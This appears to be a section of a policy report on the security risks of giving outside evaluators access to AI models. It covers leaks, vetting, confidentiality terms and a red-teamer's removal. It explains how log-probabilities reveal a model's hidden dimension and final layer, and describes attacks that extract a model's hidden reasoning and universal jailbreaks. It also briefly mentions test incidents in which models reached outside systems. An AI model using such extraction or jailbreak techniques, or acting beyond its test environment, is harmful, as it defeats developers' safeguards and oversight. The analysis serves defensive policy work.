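Grey-box testers may receive token probabilities, which pose one of the better-documented risks even though they look harmless. With enough of them, an outsider can work out a model's hidden dimension, which is the number of values the model uses to represent a text just before it scores the possible next tokens. Companies often keep this number secret because it tends to rise with the model's total size.

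A toy model shows why this is possible. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of six words and a hidden dimension of two. It reduces every prompt to two numbers, *a* and *b*, and scores each word with a fixed formula.

| Word | Formula | Prompt 1 (*a* = 3, *b* = 1) | Prompt 2 (*a* = 1, *b* = 2) | Prompt 3 (*a* = 5, *b* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | *a* | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | *b* | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| fish | *a* + *b* | 4 | 3 | 5 |
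| bird | *a* − *b* | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| horse | 2*a* + *b* | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| cow | 2*b* − *a* | −1 | 3 | −5 |

An outsider sees the scores but not *a*, *b* or the formulas. In every row, the score for prompt 3 is twice the score for prompt 1 minus the score for prompt 2. For "horse", that is 2 × 7 − 4 = 10. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, because all six scores depend on two numbers. If the hidden dimension were three, it would normally take three columns before every new one was a mixture of those already seen. An outsider can therefore find the hidden dimension by counting the independent columns.

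The scores are **z** = **W**g(p), where g(p) is the list of *h* hidden values for prompt *p* and **W** is a matrix with one row per word and *h* columns. A table of scores for many prompts can't have a rank above *h*, and it reaches *h* if the prompts are varied enough. The argument works only when the vocabulary is larger than the hidden dimension, and in practice it is much larger. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and between 4,096 and 8,192 hidden dimensions.

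APIs usually return probabilities or their logarithms instead of raw scores, but this offers little protection. A log-probability is the raw score minus a number that is the same for every word, so the differences between words' scores don't change. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proved that the probabilities obey the same limit as raw scores.

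Carlini and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. They found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for the ada model and 2,048 for babbage, and recovered the whole final layer of both, up to a mathematical transformation, for under $20. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. Finlayson and colleagues, who independently discovered the same weakness, published an estimate of about 4,096.

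The weakness doesn't extend to the rest of the model, because the layers below the last one aren't simple linear formulas. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a small model in which 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one deeper matrix could change without altering any output, so no number of queries could recover them. Khilar leaves open whether the same holds for full-size models.

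Carlini's team warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), both companies restricted queries that combined log-probabilities with logit bias, a setting that lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. This made the attack more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable. Customers lost a useful feature. One complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Logit_bias does not work now*, that the setting still influenced the model's output but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's later guide *Using GPT-5.4*, log-probabilities are available only when the model's reasoning is switched off, though this may have nothing to do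 with security.

A tester with AL2 access gets back some of what customers lost. Charnock and colleagues list the hidden dimension among the trade secrets that grey-box access could expose. That loss seems small compared with the benefit, since Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, whereas log-probabilities can save a tester thousands of queries. The leak can also help a tester, because the pattern in a model's outputs works as a signature that changes when the developer updates the model, as Finlayson and colleagues point out. An evaluator could use this signature to check whether the released model is the checkpoint it tested.

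### Distillation through queries

Distillation requires only queries and threatens developers more than disclosure of a model's hidden dimension does. Companies routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for extraction at scale through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary. An evaluator that sends prompts the developer has approved isn't doing this, however many it sends.

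Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns by Chinese companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek conducted over 150,000 of these exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and MiniMax over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In September 2026, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, including these three, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy.

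By this measure, evaluators send few queries. The 30,000 queries in the invoice example would be a fifth of DeepSeek's total and about 0.2% of MiniMax's. A rival could learn much less from so few ordinary answers than from opening its own accounts.

Raw chain of thought is more valuable. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, step by step, to use as training data. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that another group, active since July 2026, manipulated its models into revealing reasoning that the company hides from customers, without breaking into any database. OpenAI has since strengthened its defences. In its internal tests, attempts to extract the reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表*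 (2026).

Those defences don't protect raw reasoning that the company gives to a tester, as OpenAI did with METR. The tester's files then contain what the distillers were trying to get, from a model that hasn't been released yet. A rival might also pose as a tester. Anthropic named security research programmes among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and has tightened its checks on applicants.

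### What evaluators hold and what they carry

Evaluators create new sensitive material during testing, such as records of AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 and of SecureBio's method of evading DNA screening. Charnock and colleagues warn that such records, and what testers learn about weaknesses in the safety classifiers, could help an attacker if they leaked. The RUSI matrix rates evaluation data high for accidental exposure but low for weaponisation, on the grounds that threat models could help attackers choose targets. The weaponisation rating seems too low for a file that contains a working attack.

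Testers could also misuse the model themselves. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only version to assist with a cyberattack. The matrix has no row for this. It rates queries as only a medium risk for weaponisation and lists the removal of safety features as a danger of letting someone change a model's internals. A tester with a helpful-only version can only query it, but the developer has already removed the refusals. The danger to the public therefore depends on which version the tester can query as well as on how deep the access goes.

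Evaluators who work for several developers pose another risk. METR and Apollo, for example, have both tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues suggest that such evaluators could inadvertently pass on tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience and may never write down. Someone who has seen how one company designs its filters may ask a better question or make a more useful suggestion at the next. Charnock and colleagues name no case of this happening, and it would be hard to detect.

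Evaluators can also pass on tacit knowledge, a risk that fits poorly into the RUSI categories. Capability reconstruction involves an adversary, and accidental exposure involves an error or a lack of protection, but tacit knowledge can spread without either. A confidentiality agreement can more easily stop testers from handing over a document than from using what they have learned. Developers also benefit from testers' experience with other models. SecureBio could tell that GPT-5.6 Sol refused too few high-risk biology prompts only because it knew how other models had done.

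## Leaks from early-access and researcher-access programmes

LLaMA is one of four well-documented cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a model, or access to it, spread beyond the outsiders its developer had chosen. Meta's weights and those of the French company Mistral leaked. OpenAI and Anthropic kept control of their weights, but unauthorised people used their unreleased models, for about three hours in OpenAI's case and at least two weeks in Anthropic's. The four cases involved researchers, customers, artists and a vendor's contract worker. Like evaluators, these people held download links, keys and accounts, though most of them were not there to test safety.

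### Meta's LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta approved applicants case by case under a licence for non-commercial research, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta sent each successful applicant a download link. It told Vice that it shared such models so researchers could help evaluate and improve them, which makes the programme loosely similar to pre-release testing.

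In early March, a user called "llamanon" posted the weights of the smallest and largest LLaMA models on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a file-sharing method in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. The leak was easy for Meta to notice. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that someone proposed adding the torrent to LLaMA's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub to "save bandwidth", and included a link to Meta's application form, apparently to mock it.

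The leaker had accidentally left a working personal download link in the torrent. The independent AI researcher shawwn (2023) used it to download the model directly from Meta's servers and publicised the link. Meta disabled it within two hours, and about 90 minutes later shawwn had put a full copy on another company's servers. Meta also asked GitHub to take down at least one user's copy for copyright infringement, but by the first weekend people were running a compressed version on a single consumer graphics card.

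A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but said the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the public but open to every malicious person who looked for it.

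Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that, with so few protections, Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what safeguards it had used against redistribution, and whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own servers.

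The senators conceded that researchers with access to the full model can do work that is difficult with a closed system. They also had little harm to report three months after the leak. Their examples were people who used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA that the university withdrew because it gave wrong and troubling answers. LLaMA was a weak model by later standards, so the limited harm reported after its leak is weak evidence of what would happen if a stronger model leaked.

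### Mistral's "Miqu"

Mistral gave an early model to a few selected customers to start working with them quickly. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later said the company had distributed it "quite openly", and gave no details of the customers' contracts.

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The files held quantised weights, which are rounded so that a model can run on weaker computers. Users soon suspected that the model was Mistral's, because it expected prompts in Mistral's format and came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark.

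Mensch confirmed the suspicion within days. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reproduces his statement, in which he wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2, LLaMA's successor.

Mistral made no public attempt to get the model back. Mensch suggested in a comment on the Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution", and the files were still there when VentureBeat published its story. Other users had by then converted the weights back to a format suited to further training. The conversion can't restore the digits lost in rounding, but it lets people adapt the model to new purposes. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it had better models by then, but a company whose newest model leaked this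 way would have had no better means of retrieving it.

### OpenAI's Sora

Hundreds of artists had free early access to Sora, a video generator that OpenAI had previewed in February 2024 but not released. They did not have to use the tool or give feedback, but they had to use it responsibly and not share confidential details during development, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). Some of them said OpenAI also wanted to approve every video before they posted it.

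On 26 November 2024, a group of these artists published a page on Hugging Face where anyone could type a request and get a video of up to ten seconds. The page forwarded requests to OpenAI's API with authentication tokens, which work like passwords, so the public was in effect using the artists' access. In an open letter on the page, the group explained that it had joined on the promise of being "early testers, red teamers and creative partners" (quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists*, 2024), but now believed that OpenAI wanted unpaid testing and good publicity. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that the artists had helped it choose features and safeguards.

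The page stayed up for about three hours. Digital Trends' *OpenAI Sora leaked in protest of art washing* (2024) leaves open whether Hugging Face or OpenAI cut off access. OpenAI then paused access for all early users, including artists who had not joined the protest. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, noted that a leak of the weights would have been far worse. OpenAI kept the model and lost only some secrecy. People had already posted their clips on social media, and a developer who read the page's code learned that Sora existed in several versions, including a "turbo" one.

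The artists publicly broke their confidentiality duty in protest at the programme's own terms. Such a duty gives a company grounds to act against a tester after a leak, but does little to deter someone who wants publicity.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to named launch partners, such as Apple and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organisations, which were to use the model to secure their own systems.

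Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's source was an anonymous person familiar with the matter. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. Its members met in a Discord channel for finding out about unreleased models.

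Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's report, describes how the group got in. One member worked for a third-party contractor of Anthropic's and already had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software. The group then guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic used for its other models. An earlier data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train their models, had revealed that format. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the hackers broke into Mercor through a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM and allegedly took about four terabytes of data.

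According to Bloomberg, the contractor had evaluated Anthropic's models for a company that Bloomberg did not name. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) calls the employer a contractor that evaluates Anthropic models, which is a reasonable reading. But evaluating a model can mean rating its everyday answers for a training company or testing it for dangerous abilities. Anthropic told CBS News that it uses a small number of vendors to help develop its models (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). These reports do not show that the person was a safety tester or had authorisation to use Mythos.

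If Bloomberg's account is right, access granted for other models also worked for Mythos, which was a more important failure than the predictable address. A separate permission for each model would probably have kept the group out even if it had the correct address. A predictable address is not a serious weakness by itself, because a site can still check who is logging in, as bank websites do.

Accounts of the incident differ. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, dates the model's debut and the break-in to February, which must be wrong if the group got in on the day of the April announcement. A commentator in Underhill (2026), *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, said that the users had reportedly just changed a model name. This is consistent with the group having guessed the address, but it leaves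 out the contractor's permission, without which the guess might have been useless.

Anthropic has confirmed less than the press reported. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of effects on its own systems or beyond that vendor. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access. The rest of the reporting, including the group's claim to have reached other unreleased Anthropic models, depends largely on one anonymous source.

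The same source said that the group had avoided prompts about hacking and built simple websites instead, partly so that Anthropic would not notice. Anthropic could check this if it or the vendor kept logs. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the access lasted at least two weeks, because the group still had it when Bloomberg published. Nobody reported that any weights had left Anthropic's servers, so the company could end the access by closing the account or moving the model. It could not take back the model's answers, which hardly matters for a simple website but would matter a great deal for a working attack on a web browser.

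### What a developer can take back

The LLaMA and Sora leaks show the advantage of giving testers access keys instead of model weights. Meta disabled the LLaMA link in two hours, but by then other people had copies of the model and could keep distributing it. OpenAI ended the Sora leak in about three hours, and nobody could generate more videos through the leaked access after that.

Anthropic could cut off access to Mythos, as OpenAI could to its model, but strangers used Mythos for a hundred times as long because the artists announced what they were doing, while the Discord group tried to avoid attention. A developer can revoke access only once it knows of a problem, so monitoring a tester's account matters as much as the ability to revoke it. Monitoring is harder when the tester has good reasons to ask dangerous questions, or when the developer keeps no logs of the tests, as AISI wants.

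A leak by a tester also calls for different precautions from a leak through a tester's account. In the first, someone with legitimate access decides to share it, as the Sora artists did, or to share a copy of the weights, as an employee of a Mistral customer did. Selecting testers carefully and treating them decently can make this less likely. In the second, someone compromises a tester's credentials, and the remedy is better computer security. The Mythos case is somewhere between the two. The contractor belonged to the group and apparently helped it, but used permissions from another job, and the group also needed information from a breach in which the contractor had no known part.

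The motives varied as well. The Sora artists were protesting, and the Mythos group said it wanted to play with new models. Mensch attributed the Miqu leak to enthusiasm. The LLaMA leaker's motive is unknown, though leaving a personal link in the torrent was careless. None of the four cases looks like espionage, since a rival company or foreign state would want the model for itself and keep quiet about having it.

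A leak of weights can do harm whatever the leaker's motive, because anyone, including spies, can use the weights once they are public. Motive matters more when people gain access through an API. The Discord group could have asked Mythos to find flaws in real software. As far as anyone has reported, the group chose not to, and Anthropic's controls played no part in that choice.

### Tracing a leaked copy

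A developer that gives out copies of a model can try to make leaks traceable by putting a different watermark, a hidden pattern it can recognise, in each copy. The watermark in a leaked copy then shows which recipient was given it.

One simple way to mark each copy of a model is to choose a secret set of weights and nudge each weight very slightly up or down. Ten weights allow 1,024 different patterns, enough to give each of a thousand researchers a distinct copy. The developer reads the mark by comparing the leaked weights with the originals. Another method is to train each copy to give a distinctive answer to a secret prompt. The developer can then recognise the model even when it is running behind an API and the weights can't be inspected.

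Rounding can erase a mark made by slightly changing a model's weights. Suppose a weight of 0.4137 becomes 0.4139 in one researcher's copy and 0.4135 in another's. Rounded to two decimal places, all three values are 0.41, so the copies no longer differ at that weight. A practical scheme has to spread the mark over many more weights, make the changes larger, or add them after rounding. Further training can also blur a mark, and two recipients can compare their copies to see exactly which weights differ and scramble those.

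In *Might consider attribution*, a Hugging Face comment thread under the leaked Miqu files, one user asked whether the leaker had quantised the model to remove the watermark. Another replied that Mistral had given its partners an already quantised version. If so, Mistral could have added the watermark after quantising the model. Mensch knew that the leak came from a customer's employee but did not explain how he knew, so it is unclear whether the watermark identified anyone.

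The trace in the LLaMA leak was simpler. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had included in the model a unique identifier that Meta had created to track down leakers. In shawwn's first-hand account, the identifier was the leaker's personal download link, in a file that accompanied the weights. Meta could presumably have matched the link against its list of approved applicants, but this is shawwn's inference and Meta did not confirm it. The leaker could have removed the trace by deleting that one file, whereas a mark in the weights is much harder to find and remove.

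Even if a watermark survives, it identifies only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. If a thief steals a university's copy of a model and posts it, the watermark points to the university. A watermark assigned to a company may not show which employee was responsible. API keys have the same weakness, because logs record which key was used but not who used it.

A watermark also cannot stop anyone from running the model. It is mainly useful as a deterrent, and it deters only people who know about it, expect the developer to act and have something to lose. It might deter an academic who depends on future access, but it probably would not have deterred the Sora artists, who were protesting publicly. If a foreign intelligence service never publishes its copy, the developer has nothing to check for the watermark.

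### How much four leaks can show

These cases are known because the people involved chose to publicise them. Two people posted weights on public sites, a group of artists published a letter, and the Mythos users gave a demonstration to journalists. The list would not include an intruder who kept quiet, or a small leak that a developer and a tester settled in private, since neither party would have much reason to publicise it. The record is therefore biased towards leaks motivated by protest, enthusiasm or curiosity, and can't be used to estimate how common espionage is.

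David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got hold of Mythos, China already had it too. Lindner offered no evidence for this, and the known leaks can't disprove it.

The four cases are also better evidence about customers, researchers and vendors than about professional testers, because none is a confirmed leak by a formal evaluation organisation. The Mythos case, which involved a contractor, comes closest, but the evidence falls well short of confirming such a leak. The four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) occurred in tests built by an evaluation partner, but they involved models reaching outside systems, not testers leaking a model.

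This clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, because evaluation organisations have done so few tests. METR lists only twelve in partnership with developers. Even if none of them led to a leak, the chance of one could, as in the invoice example, still be high. It could be as much as 22% per evaluation (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), which no developer would accept.

A better reason to expect fewer leaks from evaluators is that fewer people are involved. Lindner thought that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos through the companies in Project Glasswing, and that a leak was bound to happen. If each person with access had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86% with 2,000 people and about 2% with a team of 20 evaluators. The 1-in-1,000 figure is invented, and colleagues' decisions are not really independent, but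 the number of people with access makes a large difference at any plausible rate.

The number of people with access is only part of the risk, however. The Sora artists had access to a product that OpenAI intended to sell, and LLaMA's recipients had a model that Meta was willing to send to any applicant it approved. A team of 20 may have access to a helpful-only model with its filters off, which the developer never intends to release, and a single leak from that team could do more harm than all the Sora videos combined.

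## Selection, vetting and confidentiality terms for individual testers

An individual who tests an unreleased model may have no employer whose security the developer can inspect, so the developer has to choose the person carefully and set terms that the person will respect. The full contracts are mostly private, but developers' calls for applicants show how they choose testers and what they ask them to sign.

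### How developers recruit individuals

OpenAI (2023) set up its Red Teaming Network to have a pool of trusted experts it could call on throughout a model's development, rather than recruiting before each launch. It looked for specialists in fields from chemistry to child safety and did not require experience with language models. OpenAI chose which members worked on each project and paid them for their time, which could be as little as five hours a year. Applications closed on 1 December 2023 and remain closed.

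OpenAI's early-access programme for safety researchers stopped taking applications on 10 January 2025. Applicants could propose new evaluations and controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model could cause serious harm. OpenAI kept the programme separate from its formal testing and published no confidentiality terms with the invitation.

The programmes still open to applicants are mostly private bounties, in which the developer chooses the participants and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's biology bounty pays for a universal jailbreak, here meaning one prompt that gets the model to answer all of the company's test questions about dangerous biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked applicants for their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan, and also invited people from a list of already vetted biology red-teamers. In July 2026,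 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The application now asks for a name, affiliation and experience.

Anthropic has similarly opened up its bounty. Its *Model safety bug bounty* began in August 2024 by invitation only, with rewards of up to $15,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now accepts applications at any time through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, and pays up to $35,000. Participants get free access to Anthropic's most advanced model with its current filters, and occasionally to unreleased filters.

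Google invites selected researchers to live hacking events called bugSWAT, where they look for security flaws in products. The first one devoted to AI, in Tokyo in April 2025, produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Google's standing AI bounty doesn't cover problems with a model's content, such as hallucinations, as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* notes. Google received over 140 reports on generative AI in its first year of rewarding them, and fixed or reduced the problem in about one in six, Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

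Google also has a "Trusted Tester" programme for its Gemini app, but it involves little trust. According to Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?*, applicants give their name, region, age and profession and say which AI assistants they use. Google wants keen users' opinions of new features for product research, not safety testing.

### What each check can detect

An identity check compares an applicant with an official document. It can catch a false name or an applicant the developer has previously banned. It also makes the confidentiality agreement easier to enforce, because a company can't easily sue someone whose real name it doesn't know. It can't detect bad intentions in someone who applies under their real name, or predict that a well-meaning tester will later change their mind, as the artists who shared their access to Sora did.

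Professional references can expose exaggerated expertise, and a former client may know whether the applicant kept earlier work confidential. But applicants choose their own referees, and a newcomer may not have any the developer recognises. OpenAI's bounty applications ask for experience or a track record and don't mention references. A tester's past conduct with the same developer is probably better evidence than references. Anthropic started its May 2025 bounty with researchers from the previous year's programme and then took new applicants, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

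A conflict-of-interest declaration can reveal a job with a rival, a large shareholding or a lawsuit against the developer. OpenAI lists "No conflicts of interest" among the published criteria for its network, but doesn't define a conflict there. Someone sent by a rival would lie on the form, but the false statement would give the developer a clear reason to end the contract. A developer might also treat a history of public criticism as a conflict, and so exclude the people most motivated to find faults.

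A background check searches for criminal convictions and false claims about past employment. It finds only recorded misconduct, so it can miss someone who leaks for the first time. OpenAI's *Supplier security measures* require suppliers to screen staff who will handle its data, as far as local law allows. The company's public calls for red-teamers don't mention background checks. Experts engaged through a supplier may therefore face stricter checks than those OpenAI engages directly.

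Developers use nationality and export-control screening to determine whether they may lawfully share something with a tester. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people are in California. A developer may also check names against sanctions lists. These checks are a poor way to find spies, since a foreign state can recruit an American and most foreigners don't work for any government. They also conflict with a developer's need for testers who know other languages and countries, and OpenAI's call for the network sought applicants from around the world.

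Even good checks reject many honest people for every leaker they stop. Suppose 1,000 people apply, five of whom would leak, and the checks catch four of those five but wrongly reject 5% of the others. The developer turns away about 50 honest applicants and still admits one leaker. In this example, picking 20 applicants at random without checks would be safer, with 0.1 expected leakers, but they would find fewer flaws than the roughly 950 people who pass the checks.

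### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI describes its checks on some customers in much more detail than its checks on red-teamers. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme verifies security professionals who want help with hacking tasks that the ordinary models would refuse. These customers use the models on their own systems or those they have permission to test, rather than evaluating the models themselves.

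OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, started in February 2026 with automated identity verification. OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to do more to prove that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI offers individuals only the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on some general models. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, adds specialised hacking models and is for approved organisations, with rare exceptions.

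An individual applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid account. The applicant first registers two secure ways of signing in, including at least one physical security key, and gives up password login. The identity check that follows includes a government ID, the "know your customer" checks used in banking, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also considers the intended use and may refuse someone who has completed every step.

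The identity check connects the account to a real person at the time of the application. The key then makes it much harder for a thief to use that account, because the secret stays on the device and can't be phished or copied like a password. Neither would stop an approved user from typing in requests on behalf of a friend.

The process also has faults that would matter if developers applied it to testers. It isn't available in every region, and OpenAI has restricted access for higher-risk entities and jurisdictions, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users*. Support staff can't overrule a rejection or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also removed some individuals' access because of a technical error in its verification process and told them to reapply. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect the measures to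 prevent all misuse.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the programme's principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". By that standard, a red-teamer with an unreleased helpful-only model should face stricter checks than a Daybreak Blue customer, whose model keeps most of its safeguards. OpenAI's public terms for red-teamers and bounty hunters mention neither an identity document nor a security key, though the company may well run stricter checks in private.

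### What testers sign

The most important clause in a confidentiality agreement defines what is confidential. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so testers must keep even their own questions secret. Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing its test questions, details of its filters, information about the models, the names of other participants, and any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". The rule on resolved jailbreaks has a security purpose, since a method that no longer works on Claude may still work on another company's model. It also prevents outsiders from checking that Anthropic fixed the problem.

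Confidentiality agreements usually make exceptions for information already public and for disclosures required by law. The public summaries of the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties don't list these exceptions, though the full agreements may. Google Fiber's *Trusted tester agreement*, which covers a broadband service rather than AI, has a typical exception for legal demands. A tester may disclose confidential information when a court or government authority demands it, but must warn the company where the law permits.

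Agreements also differ in how long the confidentiality duty lasts. Google Fiber's lasts two years. OpenAI told applicants to its network that projects often remain confidential "for an indefinite period". An indefinite term makes sense for a method of getting weapons advice out of a model, which could stay dangerous for years, but less sense for the features of an unreleased product, which stop being secret at launch. An agreement could set a short term for commercial information and a long one for dangerous information, so that testers could discuss the rest of their work sooner.

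Some agreements restrict whether testers may reveal that they took part. Anthropic lets participants mention the bounty's existence and their role in it. This permission is valuable because people who don't know that an expert has signed an agreement may mistake the expert's silence for approval of the model. OpenAI's contract excerpts for outside assessors are stricter in one respect, since they make the contract's terms confidential.

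OpenAI tells members of its network that joining won't restrict them from publishing their research, but their work for OpenAI falls under an NDA. OpenAI has itself published many of the results, in system cards and blog posts. Anthropic's participants need its express permission to publish a jailbreak, while Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish the data they submit. A tester who thinks a company has played down a finding therefore can't publish the evidence to dispute the company's account. Testing organisations have somewhat stronger rights, which a later section covers.

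The public terms for individual testers don't specify penalties for a breach. A company could normally end the person's access, sue for damages, or ask a court to forbid further disclosures. OpenAI has published harsher terms for organisations that join Trusted Access for Cyber. Under those terms, false information on the application is a material breach, OpenAI can cut off access without a refund, and a customer that breaks the rules must cover the resulting claims by third parties, without the usual limit on its liability. Unlimited liability would mean little for a private individual, who could never pay for the leak of a valuable model, so the realistic punishment is losing access and any chance of being invited back.

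### The removal of Nathan Labenz

Nathan Labenz, whose company Waymark was an OpenAI customer, received early access to GPT-4 in August 2022. He asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI put him on its red team. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz recalls that the team had about 30 members, that only half were really engaged, and that OpenAI gave them little guidance. He took no pay and tested the model 80 hours a week for two months.

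The first version tried to satisfy any request. When Labenz played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI later gave him a version it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but that version still answered when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. Labenz told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 because the good would outweigh the harm. But he worried that the company did not have the model under control and might not control a more dangerous successor either. When he asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for the release, staff said they couldn't discuss it.

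Labenz then consulted a few friends in AI safety research and told them some of what the model could do. They advised him to talk to OpenAI's board. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Meanwhile, another red-teamer Labenz had consulted told OpenAI about their conversation, and the company removed Labenz from the team for talking to people outside it. When the board member looked into his concerns, staff told her he could not be trusted. She thanked Labenz and said she would handle the matter internally.

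We know OpenAI's side only from Labenz, who doesn't describe the terms he had agreed to. Even on his account, the company had a reasonable complaint. GPT-4 was secret, rumours about it were circulating, and his friends had not heard a credible summary of its abilities until he gave them one. A developer that ignored such a disclosure could hardly expect other testers to stay quiet.

Labenz's approach to the board differed from his conversations with friends, because directors are responsible for overseeing the company and telling one of them about its own model leaks nothing to a rival. OpenAI's staff could have removed him for those conversations and still made sure the board heard his evidence. By his account, they used the indiscretion to discredit his warning, although a tester's ability to keep a secret has no bearing on whether a model will explain how to commit mass murder.

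Labenz considered going to the press or a member of Congress but decided against it. A few weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model than the one he had tested and much better safeguards. He had not known about this plan, and he took the launch as a very good sign. When a company tells testers so little, they may wrongly believe that it is ignoring a danger.

### When confidentiality should give way

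The case suggests that a tester should be able to disclose confidential information to some recipients sooner than to others. A tester should always be free to go to the developer's board or safety committee, because the information stays within the company. If that fails and the danger is serious, the tester should next be able to go to a government body that can demand the company's records and protect secrets. Such a body can find out whether the developer has a plan that the tester doesn't know about. Publication is much harder to justify before release, especially when the evidence is itself a working method of causing harm. It is easier to justify if the officials do nothing and the public is already exposed.

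Developers may reply that testers who are mistaken or want attention will abuse any exception. That is a good argument against a general right to publish, but a weak one against confidential reports to officials, where a mistaken warning mostly wastes time.

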